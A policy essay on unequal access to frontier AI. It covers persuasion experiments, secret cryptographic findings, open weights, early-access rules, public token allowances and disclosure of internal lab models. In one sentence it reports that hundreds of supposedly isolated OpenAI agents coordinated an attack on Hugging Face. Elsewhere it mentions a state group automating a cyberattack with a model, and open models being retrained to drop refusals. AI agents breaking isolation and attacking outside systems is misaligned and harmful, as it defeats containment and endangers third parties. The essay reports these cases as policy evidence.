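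Conversations averaged about seven minutes and raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions, but it was the worst of eight strategies at getting them to sign. The effect on signing was mainly among people who already supported the cause.

Signing a petition takes very little effort, and both studies paid people to take part. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the main difficulty in using AI this way may be getting people to talk to it at all, which fits what Velez and colleagues found. A party would have the least trouble with its own supporters, who might well agree to a conversation and seem to be the people AI can most easily move to act.

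A shift of 1 point could still matter. Fewer than 80,000 votes across three states decided the 2016 US presidential election, and a company with tens of millions of users could in principle change that many. But Velez and colleagues deliberately chose a subject on which few Americans have firm views. Voters' opinions of candidates they have known for years are usually harder to change. A company that tried to sway an election would also have to keep the instructions secret from its own staff, journalists and competitors.

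### Discoveries made in private

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the internet's cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online messages and payments private. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected methods, explain how they had found the weaknesses or give the exact dates. They wrote that the public was in no immediate danger.

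Anthropic had been much more open in July. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to find better attacks on HAWK, a method for signing digital documents, and on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so Anthropic could publish them safely. The December findings concerned cryptography that people rely on, which made secrecy easier to justify and the knowledge more valuable to whoever had it.

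IBM once kept a similar secret. In 1974, the company's researchers discovered a powerful general method for attacking ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis, while designing DES, which became the US government's standard cipher. They strengthened DES against the method. After talks with the National Security Agency, IBM told nobody else about it, because publication would have weakened the American advantage over other countries. The secret lasted about sixteen years, until Eli Biham and Adi Shamir found the method independently and published it around 1990.

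The companies' secret will probably not last nearly as long. Two of them found weaknesses within months of each other, and they warn in their statement that "American labs are not the only research labs". They are moving their own systems to newer, unaffected standards by mid-2027.

New standards protect only future messages, though. An intelligence agency that has been storing encrypted traffic for years might be able to read some of it now, if the weaknesses apply to the methods that protected it. A government could use what it learned against a rival politician, a judge or a journalist long after everyone had switched to better cryptography. There is no public sign that anyone has done this with the December findings, but a lead of a few months could have irreversible effects in this way.

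The companies gained little political power from the discovery. They took it to the government, much as a palace scribe would have reported a discrepancy in the accounts. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), the companies and the government coordinated to calm people after a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets. Officials learned of the discovery before courts, foreign governments and the public did, and they had a say in when everyone else would find out. If such discoveries become common, the offices that hear about them first will probably gain influence over those that do not.

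### AI as a scribe

An AI model does the work its user asks for, so using one is more like having a scribe than like knowing how to write. An official who cannot program can now tell an AI agent to write a program, much as Justin had clerks write for him.

AI differs from scribes in ways that mostly favour the person giving the orders. A king who wanted twice as many scribes had to find pupils and train them for years, and some of them might then sell his secrets or work for a rival. A company can start another thousand copies of a model in minutes. The copies are more like Tiro, Cicero's slave secretary, than like Becket, although nobody has to free them. They lack the property, courts and believers that allowed Becket to resist Henry II.

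A developer can change or withdraw a model that its customers rely on, and a government can force it to, as Anthropic found in June 2026, so it is not always clear who is in charge. A ministry that ran on a rented model would therefore depend on the developer much as an illiterate king depended on his chief scribe. It could reduce that dependence by using an open-weight model, but it would still need people who could judge the model's work.

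If AI replaces many officials, the power they had because a ruler needed them may pass to the ruler, or to the few people who can alter the model and check its work. Those people would be the nearest equivalent of a literate elite, though there might be far fewer of them than there were scribes in Egypt.

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) similarly treats AI agents as delegates that act on someone's behalf. It argues that inequality between users depends on whether people can get an agent at all, how good it is, and how many they can run. It describes having many agents as "more akin to directing a distributed workforce" than to having a better tool.

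They do not think more agents always help. Several weaker agents can sometimes outperform one stronger agent, especially if they use different models or methods. But a thousand near-identical agents tend to repeat each other's work, so each extra one may add very little. Quality also includes access and temperament, as well as intelligence. An agent with access to a court's filing system can do things that a cleverer one without access cannot, and an aggressive agent may do well in a negotiation but badly in customer service.

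Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, compare large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use information that others have gathered, and reject the idea that the models are becoming agents. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot to write a job application is drawing on thousands of earlier applicants whose letters went into its training. Farrell and colleagues worry that the few companies that own the models will keep most of the benefit. They add that societies tempered earlier technologies with institutions such as libel law and peer review, which took hard work to establish.

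Farrell and colleagues published their article in March 2025, when AI agents could do much less than they can now. Companies have since given agents long tasks with little supervision, and Sharp and colleagues describe this use better. An agent that reviews contracts can replace a clerk whether or not it has goals of its own. But the comparison with print suits persuasion well, because persuasion depends mostly on who reaches the public and how many competitors they have.

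The two views also differ on how much competition between suppliers would help. When a second printer opened in a German town, the price of a pamphlet fell for everyone, and a rich man gained little by buying a thousand copies of the same one. Competition also lowers the price of AI agents for everyone, but a rich buyer can spend the savings on more agents. A tenant might have one agent while her landlord has ten thousand. Cheap AI would be much better for her than expensive AI, but it would not make them equal.

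### Whether institutions change too slowly

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society and to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast the technology improves. In medicine, for instance, AI may speed up drug discovery, but testing new drugs on patients still takes years. Narayanan and Kapoor developed this view earlier in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), where they compared AI to electricity and the internet.

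If they are right, a short lead is hard to turn into political power. A ministry that wants to replace its officials has to buy a system, connect it to old databases, rewrite its procedures and defend itself in court. After two years of this, its six-month lead is long gone, and its opponents can use models as good as the ones it started with, particularly if Kapoor and colleagues are right that highly capable models will remain widely available.

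They also see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with a checkable answer and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. Models are improving so fast that this result may soon be out of date. But much of government is also open-ended. Officials can argue for a decade about whether a tax reform worked, because they have no equivalent of the tests that show whether a program works.

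This objection overlooks that organisations change at different speeds. Most ministries, courts and legislatures may well take years to adopt AI, but a small group that already controls an office and wants more power can move much faster. DOGE began work on 20 January 2025 and had access to the Treasury's payment systems within about two weeks. If everyone else is slow, the faster group's advantage grows. Sharp and colleagues similarly warn that unequal access may become entrenched because technology changes faster than institutions can.

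Courts blocked some of what DOGE tried to do, which supports Kapoor and colleagues' claim that institutions are an important source of stability. But a ruler determined to remove limits on his power would try to weaken those institutions before the ministries had modernised. Their objection also has little force against secret discoveries, since an agency that already intercepts messages does not need to reorganise to read them. It seems strongest for ordinary administration and the courts, where many people have to change how they work.

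### How large a lead each route needs

Hackenburg and colleagues used models ranging from GPT-4.1 to Claude Opus 4.6, released about ten months later, and found broadly similar results across them. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which compares models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, reports that an earlier generation had already surpassed human persuaders. A campaign therefore gains little from having the newest model. It needs people who will listen, so a company with an old model and a hundred million users is better placed than one with a new model but no users.

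A president who wants to replace officials with AI does not need a lead either. A model that anyone can download could be enough if it can do the officials' jobs, because the president's advantage comes from already being in charge of the ministries.

In a dispute between two parties with AI, the size of the lead matters more, and how much it matters depends on the kind of dispute. The economist Gordon Tullock proposed a simple formula for contests in which each side's chance of winning depends on the strength it brings. If *a* and *b* are the strengths of the two sides, the first wins with probability

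a^r / (a^r + b^r)

The exponent *r* measures how decisive an advantage is. When *r* is close to zero, the contest is almost a coin toss, and when it is large, the stronger side nearly always wins. If capability doubles every four months, the leader is about 1.7 times as strong as an opponent three months behind and about 3.4 times as strong as one seven months behind.

| How decisive an advantage is | Leader's chance with a 3-month lead | Leader's chance with a 7-month lead |
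|---|---|---|
| Slightly (*r* = 0.25) | 53% | 58% |
| Moderately (*r* = 1) | 63% | 77% |
| Very (*r* = 4) | 89% | 99% |

Nobody has measured *r* for any of these contests, and capability at long tasks may be a poor measure of strength in a courtroom. But *r* is probably low in most lawsuits, since a tenant who has paid her rent should usually beat a landlord who claims she has not, whoever has the better AI. It may be much higher when two agents haggle over a price and no judge or fixed rule limits the result. Small advantages also add up for a company that fights thousands of cases. If it wins 53 percent of 10,000 otherwise evenly matched disputes, it wins about 300 more than it would have without an advantage.

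When a discovery can be kept secret, being first matters more than being far ahead. If a company's model finds a security weakness one month before any other model does, only that company knows about it for that month. How long the secret remains useful depends on how soon others find it and how soon everyone can repair their systems.

A coup by people with exclusive access to the strongest AI would need the largest lead, because they would have to overcome armies, police forces and security agencies that also use AI. A defender whose model was three months older might still detect the plan. Based on the arithmetic of doubling times, a lead of a few months could be large enough if progress became much faster.

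For someone inside a government, however, the lead that matters is the one over the people who could stop him, and they may be far behind the frontier. A judge or a legislator's assistant may use a cheap chatbot much older than the best open-weight model, or no AI at all. A president's office could have AI only as good as every foreign rival's and still be years ahead of the committee that is supposed to oversee it.

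## What the history suggests for rules on AI access

The quickest way to help a committee catch up with a president's office would be to let everyone use the best models as soon as they exist. That would also help people who want to break into a hospital's computers or make a pathogen. Governments that feared books seldom had this problem, because one reader with one book could rarely kill many people. Luther's pamphlets contributed to the German Peasants' War of 1525, but thousands of peasants had to hear the arguments and decide to fight.

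### The case for restriction

In 1993 the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax from the roof of a building in Tokyo. Nobody is known to have fallen ill, because the sect had grown a harmless strain that vets use as a vaccine. Its members had money, laboratories and some scientific training, and they were prepared to kill, as they showed two years later by releasing nerve gas on the Tokyo underground. If an AI model had helped them find and correct their mistake, the first attack might have been a catastrophe.

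Attacks on computers need skill too, and AI already supplies some of it. According to Anthropic, a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model in late 2025 to automate most of an attack on about thirty targets. Louise Marie Hurel of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, cites the case in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Models have improved a great deal since that attack.

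The risk of misuse grows with the number of users. Suppose one person in a million would use a sufficiently capable model to attack strangers. ChatGPT's more than 900 million weekly users would include about 900 such people. If only 100 approved organisations had the model, with 1,000 users each, there would probably be none. The one-in-a-million figure is invented, and many of the 900 would fail or give up. But the public group is 9,000 times larger, so it would be expected to include far more attackers whatever the true rate is. This is a stronger argument for restricting access than any medieval bishop had for restricting a book.

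Restricting access does not remove the danger, though. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI's own agents, which were supposed to be isolated, coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Restrictions also delay wider access for only a limited time, since open-weight models have usually caught up within a year.

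Archbishop Arundel claimed to be protecting readers from bad translations, and North Carolina's legislators claimed to be preventing rebellion. People who restrict knowledge usually give a public-spirited reason, and many of them believe it, so we can't judge whether a restriction is justified from the stated reason alone. With AI, outsiders can also test the claim behind the restriction. Nobody could measure how reading an English Bible affected someone's soul, but an evaluator with access to a model can check whether it breaks into a browser.

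In the United States, however, officials have kept much of the evidence and the rules secret. Hurel calls this "securitisation", a security studies term for treating an issue as so urgent a threat that a small group may decide it outside ordinary politics. She accepts that frontier AI deserves some attention from security agencies, but objects that a few people are deciding who may use it, on terms that nobody else can see.

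Her first concern is that every company and government now invents its own access rules. Some security researchers do not know what kind of access a developer has given them, and the European Union's code of practice calls for "appropriate access" without defining it. She also expects other countries to turn to their own models or Chinese ones, because the United States has shown that it can cut foreigners off overnight. And she thinks a company negotiating alone with Washington may let officials shape what it sells, particularly when being a trusted partner could help it win government contracts.

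The second of these is already happening to some extent. A group of British firms, including BAE Systems and Babcock, has announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model. The evidence that companies are giving in to officials is more mixed. After a dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons led the government to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the company sued. A smaller company might not have been able to afford a lawsuit.

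RUSI's analysis contrasts the American arrangement with the EU's AI Act, which also lets officials demand access to models but sets out their powers in a published law. A government can therefore inspect dangerous models without keeping the inspection rules secret.

### Releasing model weights

Publishing a model's weights completely removes an imposed barrier. It usually also lowers the natural one, because the companies that run the model compete on price. This closely resembles the spread of pamphlets in Reformation Germany, where no bishop could recall a text once printers in a dozen towns had it.

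That helped people who wanted to read Luther, but it also means that the mistaken release of a model that gives real help in making a weapon can't be undone. Users can also retrain an open model, often quite cheaply, to stop refusing dangerous requests, so the developer's safeguards offer little protection once the weights are released.

Small companies and poorer countries gain most from open weights. When the US government asked for advice on its AI Action Plan, some organisations argued that open models would help smaller firms with fewer resources take part, according to Just Security. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the White House's framework exempts such models. In February, Chile's president announced Latam-GPT, a model for Latin America. Singapore's national programme builds on Qwen, a family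 of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

Singapore can keep the Qwen weights it has, but it cannot make Alibaba publish the next version. If Alibaba stopped and nobody replaced it, Singapore's model would soon fall behind. With capability doubling every four months, frontier models would be eight times more capable after a year. Open weights let users keep the models they have, which is useful to a court or a ministry, but they do not guarantee anyone access to models near the frontier.

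Developers should probably publish the weights of most models and hold back only those that tests show to be dangerous. How long to wait depends on the danger. Software companies can often fix a flaw within weeks of learning about it, so a model that finds flaws becomes safer to release after those companies have used it to fix their own software. Nobody can update the human immune system that quickly, so a fixed delay of a few months makes sense for hacking but much less for biological weapons. For those, the developer might have to remove the dangerous knowledge from the model or never publish the weights.

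### Keeping several independent suppliers

A customer refused by one AI company can go to another, as readers in Leipzig sent to Wittenberg for books that Duke George had banned. They could get the books there because a different prince ruled Wittenberg. London had many printers, but a single licensing system covered nearly all of them.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete hard for customers, but all three answer to the US government. A European hospital that divides its work between Claude and ChatGPT has some protection if either company raises its prices, but it would lose both if Washington barred foreigners from using them. Competition can protect users as it protected Luther's readers only if the suppliers answer to different governments. The British plan and the European Commission's new measures to build up Europe's own AI industry are meant to create such suppliers, though their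 models may be well behind the American ones.

Within one country, the law can still stop a dominant company from abusing its position. Model developers increasingly sell finished products, such as coding tools, that compete with those of smaller firms that pay to use the same models. In *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) propose banning developers from discriminating unjustly against these firms in price, speed or quality. Congress imposed a similar rule on the railroads in 1887, after farmers and small merchants complained that favoured shippers paid less. Such a rule lowers an imposed barrier, but enforcing it requires detecting the discrimination, and a slightly worse answer from a model is much harder to detect than a higher freight charge.

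Rivals may also fail. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that a collapse like those in the railroad industry could let the dominant AI firms absorb their competitors unless regulators act first. After the panic of 1893, companies that owned about a quarter of America's railroad track went into receivership, and bankers such as J. P. Morgan merged many of them into a few large systems. Like the railroads, AI companies have huge fixed costs and uncertain income.

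In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, proposes a "research commons" as an alternative to a conventional company as supplier. It would give scientists from universities and companies large amounts of computing power and access to the best models. Governments, philanthropists and businesses would pay for it. He complains that universities did much of the work behind modern AI but can now hardly use the results, because training a new frontier model costs billions of dollars.

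Konwinski takes the danger of cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously, but argues that safety comes from letting many capable people find mistakes, as it did in medicine and aviation. This is persuasive for faults in the models, which more researchers would probably find sooner, but less so for pathogens, where one person who misuses a discovery can do more harm than many careful colleagues can repair. A commons could reduce this risk by checking its members and keeping the most dangerous work in secure laboratories, but it would then have its own approved list.

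He also points to the internet, which stayed open because people such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee designed it so that anyone could build on it without permission. A few companies still came to dominate search, social media and advertising. Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025) reports that scholars at a Washington event feared AI would repeat this pattern. Konwinski concedes that a commons could not match the budgets of the largest laboratories, but hopes that scarcity would push its members towards methods the laboratories had overlooked. A commons might do more good as a source of independent experts than as a competitor.

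Competition also makes safety harder to maintain. Printers in Erfurt and Strasbourg published whatever sold. If one AI company refuses a profitable but risky request, its rivals have a reason to accept it, so governments may need minimum safety rules that apply to every company.

### Limited early access

In March 2017 Microsoft released a patch for a serious flaw in Windows. Two months later, criminals used the flaw to spread a program called WannaCry, which locked computers in about 150 countries and disrupted roughly a third of England's hospital trusts. Many of the trusts had not installed the patch. Even when defenders find a flaw before criminals do, they need time to fix it, and the people who run the computers need time to install the fix. Giving defenders early access to an AI model is meant to provide that time. Everyone else faces an imposed barrier for a while in return for a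 safer release.

Some restriction of this kind has considerable support. In May more than 60 of President Trump's allies asked him to require testing and government approval before companies released dangerous models (Axios, *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release*, 2026). OpenAI accepted a limited release of GPT-5.6 in June but did not want government control of access to become the "long-term default" (O'Brien, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026).

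Trump's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), leaves out much that such a system would need. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models the order covers. The 30-day limit applies only to the government's own early access, which comes before the trusted partners receive the model. The order sets no limit on how long the partners can use the model before the public does, and no criteria for choosing them. It creates no right that anyone could enforce in court.

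More than 25 organisations from the left and right have asked for the detailed rules. They warn in their letter that unaccountable decisions about AI would probably reduce public trust in the government (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). Stan (2026) adds in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the August briefings generally left out smaller and open-source developers, who may have to obey rules that only their larger competitors have read.

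Governments have published rules for other dangerous technologies. The consultant De Mooy (2026) explains in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that American export controls have long set public thresholds for encryption and computer hardware while keeping the assessment methods secret. She suggests doing the same for AI, so that a developer could predict before training a model whether the government would want to review it. A threshold based on computing power would be easy to measure, but developers can avoid it or make it obsolete by finding more efficient methods. She would therefore combine it with tests of what the model can do.

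### A limited release to 100 organisations

De Mooy put the number of organisations with early access in August at roughly 100. Suppose a developer has a new model that is very good at finding flaws in software and can give 100 organisations early access, but 1,000 run systems important enough to deserve it.

Without published criteria, officials and the developer would probably choose organisations they already knew. This happened with the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which the US government set up in 2021 to share information about threats. Its first members included Amazon Web Services, AT&T, Microsoft and Verizon, and the responsible agency's advisers later told it to explain how others could join. A small-town water company might never learn that the AI programme existed, while a security firm chosen for it could advertise checks that its competitors could not perform.

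If there were no end date either, a worried official could keep the model restricted by doing nothing. If the 100 organisations kept getting each new model six months before everyone else, the formula for access gaps gives them a lead of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8 times, when capability doubles every four months, and eight times when it doubles every two. Limiting the restricted release to one month would reduce these figures to about 1.2 and 1.4.

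In the version with rules, the government would first publish the criteria an organisation must meet to qualify. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists memo by Mingyan Liu, suggests four. An applicant should have a specific job to do for critical infrastructure, have adequate security, provide a public benefit that matches its commercial gain, and keep records of how it uses the model. Doing business with the developer would not count in its favour. Liu estimates that writing the criteria would cost about $2.5 million, a small fraction of the cost of training a frontier model.

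Our water company, with two people looking after its computers, might pass on need but fail on security. It would then receive a written reason and could try again, perhaps by sharing a security team with other utilities in its region. But if the appeal took six weeks and the early release lasted 30 days, the release would be over before the company could win. Appeals would have to be decided within days, or the organisers could hold back ten of the 100 places for applicants who won their appeals.

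On the thirtieth day, the developer could release the model to everyone. De Mooy would make this automatic unless the government stated its reasons and legal authority for continuing the restriction. This would improve on open-ended delay, but the Commerce Department could still cite its export-control powers, as it did in June. The end date would have little effect unless Congress limited those powers too.

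Even with perfect rules, 900 deserving organisations would have to wait. Their safety would depend heavily on which members were chosen, because ten makers of widely used software could repair flaws for millions of customers, while ten hospitals could mostly protect only themselves. If the developer produced a new model every 90 days, the same 100 members would have exclusive use of the newest one for a third of the year. An end date keeps each head start short, but only regular changes of membership stop the same organisations from getting every one. Liu recommends re-evaluating members periodically, which could lead to such changes.

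English press licensing is the nearest historical case, and it ended partly because the licensing act had an expiry date. Members of Parliament could not agree on a better system, but they could end licensing in 1695 just by letting the act lapse. A law on early access to AI should probably expire after a few years too, so that its supporters have to defend it again once people have seen how officials used it.

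### Equal capability for courts, legislatures, auditors and the press

For centuries popes supported their claim to rule in Italy with a document called the Donation of Constantine, in which the fourth-century emperor supposedly gave them authority over the western empire. In 1440 the scholar Lorenzo Valla showed that it was a forgery. Among other mistakes, its author had used words in ways no Roman of Constantine's time would have. Valla could do this because he knew Latin better than the clergy who relied on the document. He also worked for the king of Naples, who was in dispute with the pope and could protect him.

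A modern court or legislature likewise needs the skill to check a powerful institution's work and enough independence to publish what it finds. Equal capability would mean giving judges, legislators' staff and auditors models as good as those used by the offices they oversee, along with enough money to run them and people who understand the results. Oversight bodies often cannot afford much AI and may not be on an approved list, and this would lower both barriers.

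The June order directs officials to help federal agencies, state and local authorities, rural hospitals and community banks obtain security tools, including the restricted models where appropriate, but it does not mention Congress, the federal courts or journalists. Americans for Responsible Innovation compares AI oversight to banking, where outside auditors have to know what counts as a violation before they can find one.

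In the same Federation of American Scientists memo, Liu proposes independent checks on the government's reviews, since the National Security Agency both helps set the test and decides which models meet it. Non-profit research centres that already do secret work for the Pentagon would test the models and report their findings, but the agency would still make the final decision. Liu estimates the cost at $30 million to $75 million in the first year. The centres depend on the Pentagon for money, not on AI companies, so they seem better suited to catching a company's mistakes than the government's.

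Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to have experts of its own, and stopped funding it in 1995, when a new majority wanted to cut spending. A programme to give Congress good AI could end the same way, especially if the results embarrassed whoever controlled the budget.

Auditors would also do better to use a model from a different developer than the one whose model the ministry uses. The same model might miss the same errors twice, and its developer could alter both copies at once. If the work is confidential, an open-weight model on the auditors' own computers would be preferable. Some auditors will need stronger legal powers more than stronger AI, because a model can't analyse code they don't have. ProPublica could examine the program that DOGE used on veterans' contracts only because it had obtained the code.

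A government that picks which journalists can use the best AI has a new way to reward friendly ones. Releasing each model to everyone after a short wait would be safer than keeping an approved list of reporters. If journalists need a restricted model for an investigation, a university or another body outside the government could arrange access.

### Public provision of AI and training

Restrictions explain only part of the access gap, since many people cannot afford much of what is already on sale. Wheeler argues in *The AI revolution threatens a 'token divide'* (2026) that falling prices alone will not close this gap. The evidence on spending mostly supports him. Fortune (2026) reported in June that companies were spending more on AI even though tokens were getting cheaper. Uber used up its annual AI budget in four months and then limited each employee to $1,500 a month. O'Malley (2026)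 writes in *Access to AI compute is a social justice issue* that his $20 ChatGPT subscription sometimes runs out for hours or days, and that he cannot really afford the $100 version.

An Uber employee can therefore spend up to 75 times as much as O'Malley, and the ratio would stay the same if every price halved. This ratio matters in a contest, such as a tenant's dispute with her landlord. But a tenant who only wants to understand her lease needs a certain amount of AI, which falling prices will eventually let her afford. Wheeler seems right about contests but too pessimistic about tasks people do for themselves.

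Electricity is an example of what public money can do about such a gap. According to Axios, nearly 90 percent of American urban homes had electricity by 1930, but only about 10 percent of farms did. Cheaper electricity hadn't closed the gap, because running a line to a few scattered farms cost too much. The barrier arose naturally, and private companies had little reason to remove it.

President Franklin Roosevelt created the Rural Electrification Administration in May 1935, and Congress made it permanent the next year. It lent money at low interest to anyone who would build rural lines. Roosevelt's officials expected private companies to borrow most of it, but few were interested. Farmers formed cooperatives instead, typically paying five dollars each to join, and the cooperatives borrowed the rest. Standard designs and large-scale construction brought the cost of a line below $1,000 a mile,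 when companies had often quoted nearly twice that.

About 30 percent of farms had electricity by 1940 and almost half by 1945, although the war had made copper and labour scarce. In 1944 Congress fixed the interest rate at 2 percent and gave borrowers 35 years to repay. By 1950 more than three-quarters of farms had power, and by the mid-1950s more than 90 percent did. Farms took about two decades from the start of the programme to reach the level towns had reached in 1930. Some of this progress would have happened anyway as farmers grew richer after the war. There were also about two million fewer farms by then, so some of the poorest had dropped out of the figures without ever getting power.

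The agency also lent farmers money for wiring and appliances. From 1938 it sent a travelling show, which farmers called the "REA circus", around the country to demonstrate electric stoves, milking machines and feed grinders. People who use a chatbot only to look things up might need something similar.

Loans suited electricity because a line could last for decades and its users paid for the power. AI users need new computing time every month, so public provision would be a continuing expense. Frazier proposes that Congress give every American a monthly allowance of tokens to spend with any certified company. He would fund it through a charge on the largest AI developers or from the Universal Service Fund, which now subsidises telephone and internet connections. He prefers this to Sam Altman's idea of giving everyone a share of OpenAI's computing power, because that would leave a single company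 in control.

If all of America's roughly 265 million adults used an allowance worth $20 a month, it would cost about $64 billion a year, around eight times what the Universal Service Fund spends. An allowance of $2 a month would cost about $6.4 billion a year. At October's prices, that would be enough for GPT-6.1 Sol to read and summarise seven long books a month for each person, so it would cover help with a lease or a letter from an insurer. It would not pay for an agent that works all day, so the allowance could guarantee everyone some help without making contests much fairer.

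American internet programmes show how public provision can go wrong. The government set aside $42.5 billion to extend broadband, but the programme's administrator then warned states with laws on affordable service that they might lose funding, according to New America. Dine complains in *We Have the Tools to Head Off the Newest Digital Divide* that the administration boasted of cutting $20 billion from the programme. Du and Turner Lee (2025) report in *Why AI readiness requires digital literacy and inclusion* that in May 2025 the administration also withdrew $2.75 billion meant for digital skills and access.

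An older programme, E-Rate, has subsidised internet connections for schools and libraries for nearly thirty years. Gomez (2026), in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, calls it one of the country's most successful education initiatives, though she is a commissioner of the agency that runs it. E-Rate has a steady income from charges on telecommunications companies, while the other programmes depended on one-time funding from Congress. If that explains why it survived, Frazier's charge on AI developers would be safer than a grant that each new administration could reconsider.

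Training exists on a small scale. In February 2026 the Labor Department published a framework for teaching people about AI, and in June several AI companies helped raise $500 million for retraining workers. The companies have an interest in teaching people to use their products. Governments have interests too, as the Prussian schools showed, and a state that paid for everyone's AI could influence the answers they received, a risk that electric cables did not pose. Letting people choose between suppliers would reduce that risk, provided that the government could not refuse to certify a company because it disliked the AI's answers.

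### Disclosure of models used only inside laboratories

An AI company can have a model that nobody outside it has heard of, whereas even people in Sumer who could not read knew that writing existed. The closest historical parallel is IBM's secret method of attacking ciphers, which gave the company and the National Security Agency an advantage that others did not know about.

A disclosure rule would make companies report such models even if they never intended to sell them. It would not let anyone else use the models, but a regulator or legislature could learn from the reports whether the laboratories were three months or a year ahead of the public, and decide whether the other rules were adequate.

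California already has a limited version in SB 53, a law that took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from using their models internally, but the state does not have to publish the summaries. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes a proposal by OpenAI to put SB 53 and similar laws from New York and Illinois into federal law, and then stop states from making their own. That would give the country one standard, but a weak federal law could replace a stronger state one. Amodei has proposed putting independent evaluators inside the laboratories, where they could check whether a company's reports were true.

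Companies can fairly object to publishing everything, because a rival that learns a method works can save months of experiments. Anthropic gave roughly this reason for removing evidence from METR's assessment of the company's progress. A useful report could leave out the method and give the date staff began using the model, its scores on a few standard tests, how many employees could use it and what they used it for. If publishing even this at once were risky, companies could tell the government immediately and the public two or three months later. The delay should be short, because if only officials know what the laboratories have, they can use that knowledge against everyone else.

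Companies might also avoid the rule by never declaring a model finished. They test many versions during training, and engineers may start using one long before it has a name. The rule should therefore apply once employees start using a model for real work. It also needs a serious penalty. Writing about the government's duty to report, De Mooy says that an obligation without consequences "is a suggestion", and the same is true of a company's duty. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation, which is little for a company that spends billions of dollars on a single model.
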